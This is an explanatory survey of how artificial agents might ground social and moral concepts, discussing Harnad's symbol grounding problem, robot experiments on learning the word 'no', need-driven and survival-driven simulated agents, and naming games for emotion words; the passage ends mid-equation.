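# Symbol Grounding for Social and Moral Concepts in Artificial Agents

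## What it means to ground a social or moral concept

Symbol grounding is the question of how a symbol inside a system, such as a word in a computer program, comes to mean something in the world rather than merely relate to other symbols. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in the late 1980s, and his examples were visible things like horses, stripes and zebras. The same question arises for social concepts, which describe agents, their minds, their relations and their interactions ("friend", "refuse", "help"), and for moral concepts, which evaluate conduct or mark whose interests count ("wrong", "unfair", "victim"). A machine that sorts conduct into acceptable and unacceptable, or that replies to a person in pain, handles the words for such concepts, but it is harder to say what would make those words mean something to the machine itself.

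### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) argued against the view that the mind is a symbol system, a set of arbitrary tokens that a machine combines by explicit rules. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, not on what they stand for, although an outside reader can give the whole system a consistent interpretation. Harnad used the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules for exchanging Chinese characters. The man produces replies that a Chinese speaker would accept, but he doesn't understand any of the characters. Any meaning they have comes from the people outside who read them, as with the words in a book.

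Harnad's own example has two versions. In the first, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains characters with more characters, so the learner moves from entry to entry without finding out what any character means. This is difficult, but cryptologists can do something similar with ancient scripts because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. In the second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that it more closely matched a purely symbolic model of the mind. In a note he extended the claim to a learner given the whole of Chinese literature, which makes the example an early objection to large language models, the neural networks that learn by predicting text.

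He did not think every program needed grounding. An automated dictionary can be useful even though its symbols mean nothing to it, and the same presumably goes for a filter that flags abusive messages. The problem concerns systems that are claimed to understand what they say.

### Icons, categories and symbols

Harnad's proposed answer is to build symbols up from perception. The lowest level consists of iconic representations, which are analog copies of the pattern an object produces on the senses, such as the shapes a horse projects onto the retina. A learner can compare icons to judge whether two inputs are the same and how alike they are. But it cannot identify an object from icons alone, because the icons of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another.

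To do that, the learner needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things that might be confused with them. Harnad allowed that some of these representations might be innate but expected most to come from experience, and he suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning them. The network receives icons with feedback about their names and adjusts its internal weights until it names them correctly. Such feedback is a teaching signal, which is information about whether the learner applied a concept correctly.

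The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and symbolic representations are strings of them. If a learner can already pick out horses and stripes, it can acquire a new concept from "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes" without further training, and the new symbol inherits its grounding from the old ones. In principle, someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this description.

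Harnad proposed two tests of whether the scheme had worked. The formal test is whether the system meets the definition of a symbol system, and the behavioural test is whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He conceded that passing both would not guarantee that the model had captured subjective meaning.

Harnad's footnotes contain two points that matter more for "cruel" than for "zebra". Combining symbols requires logical words such as "not", "and" and "all", which Harnad took as given. He also addressed an old objection, usually made with the word "game", that the members of many categories have no feature in common. He replied that purely sensory categories must have common features, or people could not identify their members as they do, while more abstract categories may rest on descriptions. On this account, "cruel" needs a description whose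 words lead back, through however many steps, to something perceptible, even if cruelty has no characteristic look, but Harnad did not offer such a description.

### Four kinds of link

Direct grounding is learning a concept by perceiving or acting on its instances and being open to correction, as with the horse. Indirect grounding is learning it from a description in words the learner has already grounded, as with the zebra. The difference lies in the learner's history, so the same concept can be grounded directly for one person and indirectly for another. People blind from birth, for example, can learn a good deal about colour from description. *Consensus Paper* (Banks, Borghi and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that they know red is closer to orange than to green and can reason about what colours cause. In a study of 12 such participants, they also judged colours much as sighted people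 do on many emotional scales, though individuals varied considerably.

Reinboth and Farkaš (2022), in *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts*, similarly distinguish a direct pathway, through perception, action, emotion and interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), from an indirect one, through language and social interaction. They treat abstractness as a matter of degree and hold that every concept ultimately depends on the direct pathway. Their indirect pathway includes what people learn by interacting with one another as well as what they learn from descriptions.

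Grounding can also link a concept to different kinds of things. Referential grounding links a representation to the thing in the world it is about. Affective grounding links a concept to the agent's own needs, internal states or evaluative reactions. An agent could have referential grounding without affective grounding if it recognised cruelty in every case where a human judge would, but had nothing at stake in any of them. A machine could also have an affective link without the right referential one. If the sound of crying put it into a state of alarm, it would react to crying in a film soundtrack but not to a victim who made no noise.

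The term "grounding" tends to hide the difference between identifying harm and minding it. Reinboth and Farkaš present their account as an answer to the symbol grounding problem, and put emotion and perception on the same pathway. That may be right for people, in whom the two usually occur together, but in a machine they can be completely separate. Harnad's behavioural test covers only reference, since an agent can discriminate, identify and describe harm without minding it.

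### "Cup", "promise" and "cruel"

Cups vary, but most are hollow and fit the hand, so a teacher can hold one up as an example and correct a child who calls a bowl a cup. Promises have no common physical form. A person can make one with a signature, a nod or the sentence "I'll be there at six", but the same sentence is only a forecast when it comes from someone reading out a timetable. Whether the words are a promise depends on whether the speaker meant to bind herself and whether the people around her accept a rule that makes such words binding, neither of which a camera records.

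"Cruel" covers an even wider range of acts, from a kick to a joke to a week of silence. A dentist and a torturer may move the same drill in the same way and cause the same cry, but they differ in purpose and in whether the person in the chair agreed to it. Two spectators at a bullfight can agree on everything the bull undergoes and still disagree about whether it was cruel. People also disagree about whether a mug is a cup, but the answer has few consequences.

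Part of this difficulty is what psychologists call abstractness. In *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a group of 52 scholars voted on definitions of the field's main terms. 95% endorsed a definition on which people understand an abstract concept primarily through language, with some help from inner experience such as emotion. The definition adds that instances of such concepts often look, sound or feel different from one another. Asifa Majid, a member of the group, objected that members of concrete categories can also look quite different, as male and female ducks do. The objection is fair, and it suggests that the lack of a common appearance is the smallest of the obstacles. A learner can store two appearances under the name "duck", but no list of appearances is enough to identify cruelty, because the next case may resemble none of the earlier ones,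 and an act that does resemble them, such as dentistry, may not be cruel.

Disagreement is a separate problem because it affects the teaching signal. Banks and colleagues report that abstract concepts vary more than concrete ones across individuals and cultures. Borghi, Mazzuca and Tummolini (2025), in *The role of social interaction in the formation and use of abstract concepts*, distinguish abstract concepts with a fairly determinate meaning, such as some scientific ones, from those whose meaning stays vague and open to negotiation. "Cruel" seems to be one of the vague ones. An agent that learns it by correction will therefore learn its teachers' version, and different teachers could have taught it a different concept from the same scenes.

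### How people ground abstract words

People acquire social and moral concepts, so accounts of how they do so may suggest a method for artificial agents. The best-known accounts appeal to bodily simulation. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) describe two versions in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*. In perceptual symbol systems, having a concept means re-activating fragments of earlier experience. To grasp "true", a person might imagine a cup on the table, look at the table, and notice that what they see matches what they imagined. The experience of the match grounds the word. In conceptual metaphor theory, an abstract concept borrows its structure from a more concrete one, as when people speak of affection as warmth.

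Some evidence suggests that people understand words partly through bodily simulation. Understanding the word "kick" involves brain areas similar to those active in kicking. Even "not", which Harnad left ungrounded, may have a bodily side. Banks and colleagues review experiments in which negated sentences engaged the mechanisms that people use to hold back a movement. But this activity could result from understanding a word rather than constitute it. *The experiential basis of concepts* cites findings that patients with lesions in the motor cortex still comprehend action verbs. It also cites a meta-analysis of nearly 120 neuroimaging studies that tied abstract meanings more to linguistic, emotional and social associations. Simulation alone therefore seems too narrow a basis for grounding "promise".

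Emotion and interoception are a second, obvious candidate for grounding moral words. *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception* reports that the right anterior insula, a brain region crucial for sensing the body's internal state, causally supports the emotional and social dimensions of abstract words. If that holds up, the link to feeling may be part of how people represent such words rather than a reaction that comes afterwards. But feeling cannot explain all abstract concepts. Marina Bedny, dissenting from the glossary's definition, pointed out that numbers, gravity and the word "if" have little to do with it.

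The remaining family of accounts emphasizes the role of language and other people. The main one is the Words as Social Tools theory, which Borghi, Barca and colleagues (2019) set out in *Words as social tools*. The theory keeps the claim that all concepts have some basis in perception and action, but adds that abstract ones depend more on language because people learn them differently. *The body and the fading away of abstract concepts and words* explains that a child can see a book while hearing the word "book", but has to rely more on the surrounding talk to learn an abstract word. The theory also predicts that abstract concepts vary more across languages and that using them activates the motor system of the mouth. In the more recent version by Borghi, Mazzuca and Tummolini, people check how well they understand an abstract word, then turn to others to fill gaps in their understanding or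 settle on a meaning together.

Direct evidence for the social part is recent and limited. In *The impact of social interaction on abstract concepts*, Goriachun, Mirault and colleagues (2026) call earlier findings scarce and mixed. They had 60 French speakers classify 100 nouns, once as social or nonsocial and once as abstract or concrete. Forty worked in silent face-to-face pairs and 20 worked alone. In pairs, people classified abstract social words (e.g. "guidance") as social faster and more accurately than concrete social words (e.g. "neighbour"). People working alone showed no such advantage. The pairs made more errors on the same abstract social words when judging whether they were abstract or concrete. Accuracy fell to 61% among participants who often looked at their partner, compared with 96% among the other paired participants and those working alone. The researchers think a partner's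 presence brings concrete social situations to mind, which makes the words seem less abstract.

This result is interesting but has limited bearing on grounding. The pairs saw after each word whether they had agreed, while the people working alone got no such feedback, so the effect of company can't be separated from the effect of feedback. The experimenters also waited until after the experiment to divide participants by how often they had looked at their partner. Everyone in the study already knew the words, so the experiment concerns how company affects the use of a meaning and leaves open how anyone acquired it.

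According to Friedrich and colleagues, the most widely accepted position today is a hybrid one, in which concepts draw on bodily, emotional, linguistic and social sources as well as non-sensory formats. Banks and colleagues add that the mixture varies by type of concept, with interoception mattering more for emotional concepts and sensorimotor experience for concepts of quantity. Bedny disagrees more fundamentally. She argued that infants who cannot yet speak already have concepts of cause and agent, so language builds on existing abstract ideas. If she is right, a machine that starts without those ideas faces a harder task than a child does.

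### Zero semantic commitment

Children also have help from adults who know what the words mean. But if a designer or trainer supplies meaning to an artificial agent, the agent may only be borrowing it, and its symbols may still depend on Harnad's outside reader. *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, turns this concern into a formal requirement, the zero semantic commitment condition. A valid solution may not presuppose meanings already installed in the agent (innatism) or rely on meanings that someone who already understands the symbols uploads from outside (externalism). The agent may have sensors, motors, algorithms and even "educational" resources, as long as none of them already contains meanings. Taddeo and Floridi had earlier reviewed eight strategies for solving the problem and concluded that all of them fail.

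Harnad's own scheme has the difficulty, since meaning seems to enter it through either the teacher or the design. His network learns "horse" from icons that come with names, and whoever provided the names knew what a horse was. Without the names, the network would still have to group its icons by some standard of similarity, which the designer would have chosen.

Taddeo and Floridi try to avoid both by starting from action. Their imaginary robot has two parts. One moves about a laboratory and enters a distinct internal state for each type of action or input. The other attaches symbols to those states. A symbol therefore begins as the name of the state the robot enters when it turns left, or when its sensors register a dark place, and nobody has supplied that name. A sceptic could still object that whoever fitted the light sensor had already decided that light and dark were worth distinguishing.

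Even if the proposal works for "turning left", it is far from explaining "promise" or "cruel". Taddeo and Floridi insist that at the first stage a symbol gets its meaning from the action, not from the action's goal. Convention and agreement play no part until the agents begin to communicate and develop a shared vocabulary. Yet a promise hardly exists without convention, and whether hurting someone is cruel often depends on the purpose. The usual ways of teaching a machine these concepts also all seem to breach the condition, since they rely on labels from human annotators, a reward defined by a designer, or a built-in detector for cries of distress.

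People probably do not satisfy this requirement either. Adults correct children's use of "unfair" for years, and if Bedny is right about infants, children do not start with no knowledge. The requirement is therefore more useful as a measure of how much of the meaning the designer supplied and how much the agent had to work out than as a pass mark.

### What to ask of an artificial agent

When someone claims that a machine has a concept of harm, the first question is what the machine has linked that concept to. It could be a pattern in images, the words that tend to appear near "harm" in text, a state of the machine's own body, or some combination. These support very different claims about what the machine understands and whether harm matters to it.

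The source of the teaching signal also matters. A concept based on annotators' labels reflects their judgements, including their disagreements, while one based on an innate detector can at first be no better than the cues that trigger the detector.

Lastly, does the concept extend to beings that the machine has never perceived? The zebra example shows how it could, provided that the description is good and the machine has properly grounded the words in it. A machine that learned the concept of harm from crying children may fail to apply it to a fish, which does not cry, or to a person it knows only from a written report.

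## Robots that learned to say no

"No" is typically among the first ten words a child says, but it doesn't name anything a teacher could hold up. So a robot that learns words by linking them to what its cameras and joints register has nothing obvious to link "no" to. In *Robots That Say "No"* (2017), Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire tried linking the word to the robot's own state of liking or disliking something. Their robot was an iCub, a humanoid that resembles a small child.

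### From a dislike to a word

The robot sat across a table from one participant at a time, with five cardboard boxes between them, each printed with a shape such as a heart or a crescent moon. Ten participants each had five sessions of about five minutes. The experimenters asked them to teach the robot about the objects and to talk to it as if it were a two-year-old. They told participants that the robot had likes and dislikes, but not that the study was about negation.

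The experimenters set the robot's likes and dislikes by giving every box a value of +1, 0 or −1 before each session. They changed the values between sessions so that participants could not know in advance which boxes to avoid. The heart box, for example, had the values +1, −1, 0, +1 and −1 over the five sessions. When a participant picked up a box, its value set the robot's motivational state. At +1 the robot smiled and held out its hand, palm up. At −1 it frowned and turned its head and eyes away. If the box stayed in front of it, the robot turned away again, which could look like a shake of the head. At 0 it kept a neutral face and looked back and forth between the box and the person.

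People commented on these displays as they taught. After each session the experimenters transcribed the speech by hand, and a program divided it into utterances and kept only the most stressed word from each. It scored every word by a simple formula:

salience = pitch × loudness × duration

Pitch and loudness here mean the highest values reached within the word, and the program first put all three measures on a common scale. If someone said "No, you don't like that" with the emphasis on "no", the program kept only "no".

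The program then attached the word to a record of the robot's state while the person was speaking. The record included the box in view, the robot's current behaviour and its motivation value, so "no" might be stored with the heart, turning away and −1. These pairs formed the robot's vocabulary, which started empty for each participant, so the robot could say only words that person had used.

In the next session, whenever the participant presented a box, the robot compared its current state with the stored ones about 30 times a second. A nearest-neighbour method found the word with the most similar records. That word's score rose while the others fell, and when a score reached a threshold, the robot said the word aloud. Suppose the robot stored "no" with the heart in session two. In session three, the heart is neutral but the moon has a value of −1. When the participant picks up the moon,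 the robot frowns and turns away, so its state matches the old record in everything except the box. It says "no" unless another word matches better.

### Adults who voice a refusal and adults who forbid

The experiment tested one hypothesis about how children learn the word "no". The psychologists Joanna Ryan and Roy Pea had suggested that adults put a child's feelings and intentions into words. When a toddler turns away from a spoon, the parent says "no, you don't want that", and the toddler hears "no" while feeling unwilling. Förster and colleagues call such remarks negative intent interpretations.

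René Spitz proposed a different origin in 1957. On his account, a parent says "no" while stopping the child from doing something. The child associates the word with the resulting frustration, and later identifies with the parent and uses the word to refuse. Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Robots Learning to Say "No"*, tested this by adding forbidden objects to the same set-up. Ten participants again had five sessions each. In the first three, coloured dots marked two or three of the boxes as forbidden, and participants had to stop the robot from touching these boxes by pushing its arm back. A push turned the robot's motivation negative and made it frown. The last two sessions repeated the original set-up so the researchers could compare how the robot used negative words in the two experiments.

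They used an earlier study by Saunders and colleagues as a baseline. In that study, nine people taught the same robot in the same room, but the robot showed no likes or dislikes. The rate of negative utterances was 332% higher than the baseline in the rejection experiment and 391% higher in the prohibition experiment. "No" ranked 50th among the words people used in the baseline study and was among the ten most frequent in both later experiments.

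Coders sorted the participants' negative utterances by function. The table gives the share of each type, and how often a negation word was the stressed word that entered the robot's memory.

| Type of negative utterance | Rejection: share | Rejection: stressed | Prohibition: share | Prohibition: stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the robot's feelings ("no, you don't like it") | 31% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
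| Question about its feelings ("you don't like it?") | 30% | 49% | 18% | 42% |
| Factual denial ("no, it's not a heart") | 22% | 29% | 11% | 32% |
| Prohibition ("no, you can't touch that") | – | – | 21% | 61% |

The robot used negative words much worse after the prohibition sessions, although Förster and colleagues had predicted that it would use them better. They expected this because every prohibition contained a negation word, while people could voice a dislike without one, as in "why are you sad?". Coders judged whether each of the robot's negative utterances was appropriate to the conversation. In the last two sessions, the average share judged appropriate was 74% in the rejection experiment and 33% in the prohibition experiment (p = 0.008). When the researchers left out robots with fewer than ten negative utterances, the averages were 64% and 28% (p = 0.013). Both comparisons also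 leave out four participants whose robot produced no negative words in those sessions.

These percentages are rough and there is little to compare them with, so the gap between the experiments is more informative than either percentage alone. One coder judged all the utterances and a second judged about a fifth of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they reached 0.74 when classifying the participants' negative utterances, but only 0.41 to 0.46 on the robot's. Förster and colleagues found no data on how often toddlers use "no" appropriately, and neither experiment included a robot that said "no" at random. Such a robot would sometimes have been right, since two of the five boxes had a value of −1 in every session.

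Timing probably explains the gap. The learning method pairs a word with whatever state the robot is in while the person speaks. People usually put the robot's dislike into words after it frowned, so about two thirds of the negative interpretations in both experiments came while the robot's motivation was negative, and fewer than a tenth came while it was positive. Prohibitions tended to come while the robot was reaching for a box with a positive value. Participants were supposed to push its arm back, but 46% of the time they uttered the prohibition without pushing, and another 12% of the time they spoke before they pushed. Only 18% of prohibitions coincided with a push. Some participants held the forbidden box out of reach. This would probably frustrate a toddler, but the robot had no goal that it could fail to reach, so its motivation stayed positive and the program stored "no" alongside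 a smile and an outstretched hand.

This is weak evidence against Spitz. His account depends on the child being frustrated and later taking the parent's role, and the robot could do neither, since it had no concept of self or other. The two experiments also didn't test the hypotheses directly against each other, because participants in the prohibition experiment still voiced the robot's dislikes. Förster and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out either account. They argue that if prohibition is the main source of children's first "no", simple association is probably too weak to explain how children learn it. A learner with its own goals could become frustrated when someone blocks them. They also suggest that a sharp tone of voice may directly worsen the child's mood, in which case association might be enough.

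### What the robot's "no" means

The experimenters assigned the robot's likes and dislikes, but they didn't tell the program which words to learn or which state each word went with. If a participant had said "yuck" at every frown, the robot would have learned "yuck". This is an advance on a rule that makes a robot say "no" whenever a value is negative. The experiments still fail Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantic commitment condition, because the teachers already knew what "no" meant.

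It is less clear that the word was linked to affect. In the rejection experiment, the robot turned away from every box with a motivation value of −1 and from no others. The stored records therefore held the same information as both a motivation value and a behaviour, so the robot might have chosen its words just as well without the motivation value. "No" could equally have been its word for turning away. In the prohibition experiment, negative motivation and turning away did not always occur together, because a push made the robot frown without turning away. However, fewer than a fifth of the prohibitions coincided with a push.

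Even if the word was linked to the motivation value, that value was a poor substitute for dislike. Nothing in the robot's own history explained why the heart was good in one session and bad in the next, and receiving a disliked box did the robot no harm. If the participant ignored its "no", the robot only turned away more. The robot's "no" was affectively grounded in the sense that it was linked to an internal state, but that state affected only the robot's expression, movements and choice of words.

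The robot's "no" also lacked most of what makes a refusal social. When a toddler says "no" to a spoonful of peas, she is telling the person holding the spoon to stop. The robot could not detect when someone was speaking to it, so it could answer a question only by luck. Coders were often unsure whether a "no" meant "that isn't a heart" or "I don't want to play". Förster and colleagues attribute this partly to delays, because a "no" that comes more than about a second after a remark no longer sounds like a reply to it. The robot could not combine "no" with "heart" to describe a box with some other shape on it, so its "no" was not the logical "not" that Harnad took as given either.

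The robot could tell a person, with moderate reliability, that it was unwilling to take something, which is one of the ways toddlers use "no." People who didn't know the purpose of the experiment taught it this just by talking to it.

### Building "reject" out of simpler words

Stramandinoli, Marocco and Cangelosi grounded higher-order words indirectly. In their 2012 model, a robot builds words such as "give" and "reject" from action words it has already grounded. In a 2017 model, they based "use" and "make" on verbs like "cut" and "slide", as Förster and colleagues describe.

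Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot has learned "push" by pushing things and "frown" by frowning. A trainer then gives it the definition "reject" = "push" & "frown". When the robot hears "reject", it can retrieve the two actions and perform them on a box it has never been asked to reject. The new word gets its link to the world from the two old ones, as "zebra" does in Harnad's example.

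But someone who shoves a heavy suitcase and grimaces isn't rejecting it. Rejecting something means being unwilling to accept it, and usually someone else has offered it. The trainer could add "offer" to the definition, but "offer" is a social concept too, and whether a person holding a box is offering it depends on what they intend. Förster and colleagues make a similar complaint. They count the 2017 model as progress, but do not see how the approach would help with "no", "hi" or "sad". The two methods could still work together. If a robot already had a word for its own negative state, a definition of "reject" could include that word as well as the movements, and so cover unwillingness too.

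### Words that satisfy a need

More recent experiments give robots needs instead of arbitrary likes. The idea is older than these experiments. According to Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Fujita and colleagues had earlier associated the names of objects with predicted changes in a robot's internal variables. Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, let the robot start the conversation. They used a simulated version of Reachy, a humanoid robot, with internal levels for hunger, thirst and curiosity. Each level falls over time until someone hands over the right object, which is a cookie, a drink or a teddy bear. The robot's motivation to satisfy a need is

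m = d + d × s

where d is the gap between the current level and the ideal one, and s is how strongly the robot perceives something that would satisfy the need. If the hunger gap is 0.6 and a cookie is in view with a strength of 0.5, the motivation is 0.9.

When one motivation reaches a threshold, the robot says a nonsense word such as "nana" or "pada". At first it picks the word at random, and the human partner must guess what it needs. If the partner hands over the right object, the word gets a reward of +1 for that need, and otherwise −1. Over many rounds, the robot should settle on a word for each need while the partner learns what each word means.

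Reachy differs from the iCub in its teaching signal. The iCub stored "no" because somebody said it at the right moment, whereas Reachy keeps "nana" because saying it while hungry produced a cookie. Reachy uses words to get things, and it can learn when it has chosen badly. Förster and colleagues had suggested this kind of reinforcement learning to address the iCub's difficulties. But Reachy's vocabulary is a set of requests, and its only way to turn anything down is a sad display when the object is wrong.

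The evidence that it works is preliminary. Six people took part in the pilot, in sessions of roughly 13 to 16 rounds. With three of them, the robot used a different happy gesture for each need, such as a nod for thirst. With the other three, its happy gestures were random. The robot earned a higher average reward when the gestures were distinct, but it did not settle on a full vocabulary in either group, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) reports a significant improvement from distinct gestures in a similar set-up. The gestures work by helping the human partner learn, so these results are more relevant to how the person and the robot come to share a word than to what the word means to the robot.

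Reachy's needs still have little effect on it. If it goes hungry, it keeps asking, and Chen and Chen point out that an empty level does not reduce its abilities.

### Refusing when refusal has a price

Chen and Chen wanted an agent whose words affect how long it lasts. Their simulated agent starts with 350 points of health, which can fall but never rise, and its life ends permanently when they run out. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, phrased either politely or as a transaction. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and propose an exchange, refuse and appeal for protection, or refuse silently. If it speaks, the partner may protect it from the wear that the environment causes during that encounter.

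The agent scores each spoken option by how much life it can expect to have left:

value = p × (life left if protected) + (1 − p) × (life left if unprotected)

Here p is the chance of protection, which the agent estimates from earlier encounters with similar wording and with the same partner. At full health, an agent loses about 4 points in an unprotected encounter, 1.75 by answering and 0.25 by appealing without answering. Answering is therefore better than silence only if the chance of protection is above roughly 44%, while an appeal is better than silence above about 6%. Few refusals were silent, as these thresholds would suggest. In one population, 200 agents answered in 70% of their later encounters and refused silently in under 3%, so most of their refusals were also requests for help.

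The agents learned from their partners. Some grew up among partners who tended to protect them when they answered polite requests with an appeal and transactional requests with an exchange. Others grew up with the opposite pattern. After 60 encounters, the two groups had acquired opposite habits, which carried over to new requests from unfamiliar partners. The habits largely disappeared when Chen and Chen shuffled the pairings of phrasing and outcome in the agents' memories. An agent's reply to the same polite sentence therefore depended on its history. Its health mattered less. When Chen and Chen compared agents with 50 expected encounters left to agents with one, taking health into account shifted only about 5% of the probability from some actions to others.

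They describe the agent as having "synthetic linguistic agency", meaning that it has a continuing body, that it and its partners influence each other through language, and that its continued existence is at risk. Six earlier systems already meet their criteria. To show that the risk matters, they ran a version in which health returned to its starting level after every encounter. The agents still used what they had learned about language, but a well-chosen reply no longer left them healthier in the next encounter. This result follows almost automatically from the reset, so it is more a check that the simulation works as designed than a discovery about language.

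In one respect, the study is a weaker example of learning what "no" means than the iCub work. The designers supplied refusal as an action, and a program turned each chosen action into fixed text. The agent's partners followed scripts, and no people took part. The agent learned when refusing benefits it, whereas the iCub learned a word for unwillingness from people who were free to say anything. Chen and Chen also decided what counts as damage, just as Förster and colleagues decided which boxes the iCub disliked, although in Chen and Chen's simulation the assigned number determines how long the agent survives.

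## Agents that agree on words for emotions

The iCub learned its words from people who already used them. When no agent in a group has the words yet, the agents have to agree on them. Each agent has its own sensors, forms its own categories and cannot inspect what a word means to another, yet the group must come to use its words alike. This is the social form of the grounding problem, and it is harder for emotions than for colours because two agents can look at the same red card but cannot sense each other's racing hearts.

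### Guessing the colour

One way to study the problem is to let robots invent a vocabulary. In a naming game, agents meet in pairs and name things until the whole group uses the same words. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) reviews a decade of such experiments in Brussels and Paris. The early ones, known as Talking Heads, used cameras that could pan and tilt, and later ones used humanoid robots. His main example is a colour guessing game.

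Two robots walk up to a table of coloured samples. One, chosen at random, becomes the speaker and picks a sample as its topic, such as a green one next to a blue and a red. It looks for a colour category that fits the topic and none of the other samples. Each category is a region around a stored example colour. If no category singles out the topic, the speaker adds a new one. It then says its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".

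The hearer looks up the category it links to "wabado" and points to the sample that fits. If it points to the green sample, both robots strengthen their link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If it points to the blue one, both weaken the link they used. A hearer that doesn't know the word can work out a likely meaning once it learns which sample the speaker meant.

Agents use successful words more often, which makes those words more successful. This was enough for a population of 20 agents to develop a shared vocabulary and succeed at the game almost every time. Their colour categories also became more alike, though never identical. Agents that only practised telling the samples apart, without naming them, developed categories that varied more from one agent to another.

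Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He compared his robots with Shakey, a robot of the early 1970s that could obey a command to approach a pyramid. Shakey's programmers had written the meaning of "pyramid" into its code. Steels thought robots trained on labelled examples depended on people in the same way. In the colour game, nobody supplies the categories or the words, and agents that failed to coordinate them would succeed only by chance.

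This comes closer to Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantic commitment condition than the iCub did, since no participant knows the words in advance. But the designers did supply the game, including the pointing and the goal of being understood. Steels held that a distinction has meaning only if it matters to the agent, for instance to its survival or its social relations. When an audience member asked what the robots gained by aligning their words, he replied that communication would otherwise fail. Colour therefore matters to these robots only because the game requires them to name it.

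The claim is also narrower than the title suggests. Steels sets aside words such as "serendipity" and "holy water", which he thinks nobody could ground through perception, and "promise" probably belongs with them. Emotion words fall between these and words that can be grounded through perception, since anger shows in the face and voice but also involves bodily sensations that only the angry person feels.

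### A hearer that can turn a word down

In Steels's game, the hearer finds out whether it guessed right. In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) consider this feedback unrealistic, because children learn most of their words without it. Their game relies instead on joint attention, meaning that both agents know they are attending to the same object. The hearer decides whether to adopt the speaker's word.

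Each agent keeps a current word for every object. For every word it also keeps a category, which is a probability distribution over the internal states that the word covers. The speaker draws a word at random, favouring words that fit its own internal state. The hearer accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P(z | proposed word) / P(z | current word))

where z is the hearer's internal state and P(z | word) is how probable that state is under the hearer's own category for the word. If the hearer rejects the proposal, it keeps its current word. After a pass through all the objects, the hearer updates its categories to fit the words it now holds, and the two agents swap roles.

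In an invented example, two agents react to the same event, and each agent's internal state is a single number for arousal. The hearer's arousal is 0.3. Its current word for the event is word 2, which it uses for states around 0.2. The speaker proposes word 7, which the hearer uses for states around 0.6. If both categories are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, the fit is proportional to exp(−distance² / 0.08). That gives 0.88 for word 2 and 0.32 for word 7, so r = 0.32 / 0.88, or about 0.37. The hearer will switch to word 7 in 37% of such cases. If its arousal were 0.5, word 7 would fit better, r would be about 2.7, and the hearer would always switch.

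The formula comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method of sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. An observer with access to both agents' internal states would choose a word with a probability that follows

P(word | both states) ∝ P(word) × P(speaker's state | word) × P(hearer's state | word)

The speaker already accounted for the first two factors when choosing what to say, so they cancel, and the hearer only has to check the last one. Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the game therefore samples words from the two agents' combined evidence, although neither sees the other's state. The result holds only approximately when the agents use neural networks.

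### Language as pooled perception

This result led Taniguchi to the collective predictive coding hypothesis. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal model when the predictions fail. The collective version holds that a society does something similar through language. People perceive different parts of the world, propose names, and accept or reject the names others propose, so the language comes to encode what many people have perceived. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people looking at one apple, where the word "apple" helps each of them predict their own observations and also connects their different views. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) extends the idea to large language models, which learn from the text such societies produce.

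According to *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024), the hypothesis depends on people treating each other's words roughly as the algorithm does. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, tested this condition by having people play a naming game and comparing their decisions with the algorithm's acceptance probabilities. They concluded that the theory can explain how people settled on names. But a laboratory game leaves out many of the reasons people adopt a word, such as deference to a parent or a doctor. Someone who defers adds no evidence of their own, so a widely shared word may reflect the perceptions of only a few people.

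There is also an assumption about the world. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, derive why attending to the same object makes a shared word possible. When one object causes both agents' internal states, z₁ and z₂, the states become statistically related, and the strength of the relation is

V = log [P(z₁, z₂) / (P(z₁) × P(z₂))]

V is positive when two states occur together more often than they would by chance. If the objects in the world fall into categories, the category explains part of this relation, and the agents can use a label for that category as their shared word. The derivation assumes that the categories already exist, which is reasonable for apples and pears, but psychologists disagree about whether emotions fall into natural categories.

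### Two agents with different bodies

The theory of constructed emotion, associated with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, holds that the brain has no built-in circuit for each emotion and that people instead learn categories such as "anger" and use them to interpret their bodily sensations. On this view, a racing heart can be anxiety before an exam and excitement before a party. Because bodies differ, the same category may cover different sensations in different people. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked whether two simulated agents with different bodies could still come to share emotion categories.

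The study used videos in which 24 actors speak while portraying one of eight emotional states: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted or surprised. Agent A received the clips of the 12 men and agent B those of the 12 women. Each clip stood for the agent's own reaction to an event, as if the two agents had watched a film together and each had noticed its own face, voice and body. The strengths of 35 facial measurements in each frame represented the face, and 60 sound features at each time step represented the voice.

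The bodily state was artificial. It had two dimensions, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal, and each emotion had a fixed point on them. Happy was at 0.9 for valence and 0.5 for arousal, and fearful was at −0.8 and 0.7. The signal wandered around the point for the clip's emotion according to

dX = θ(μ − X)dt + σdW
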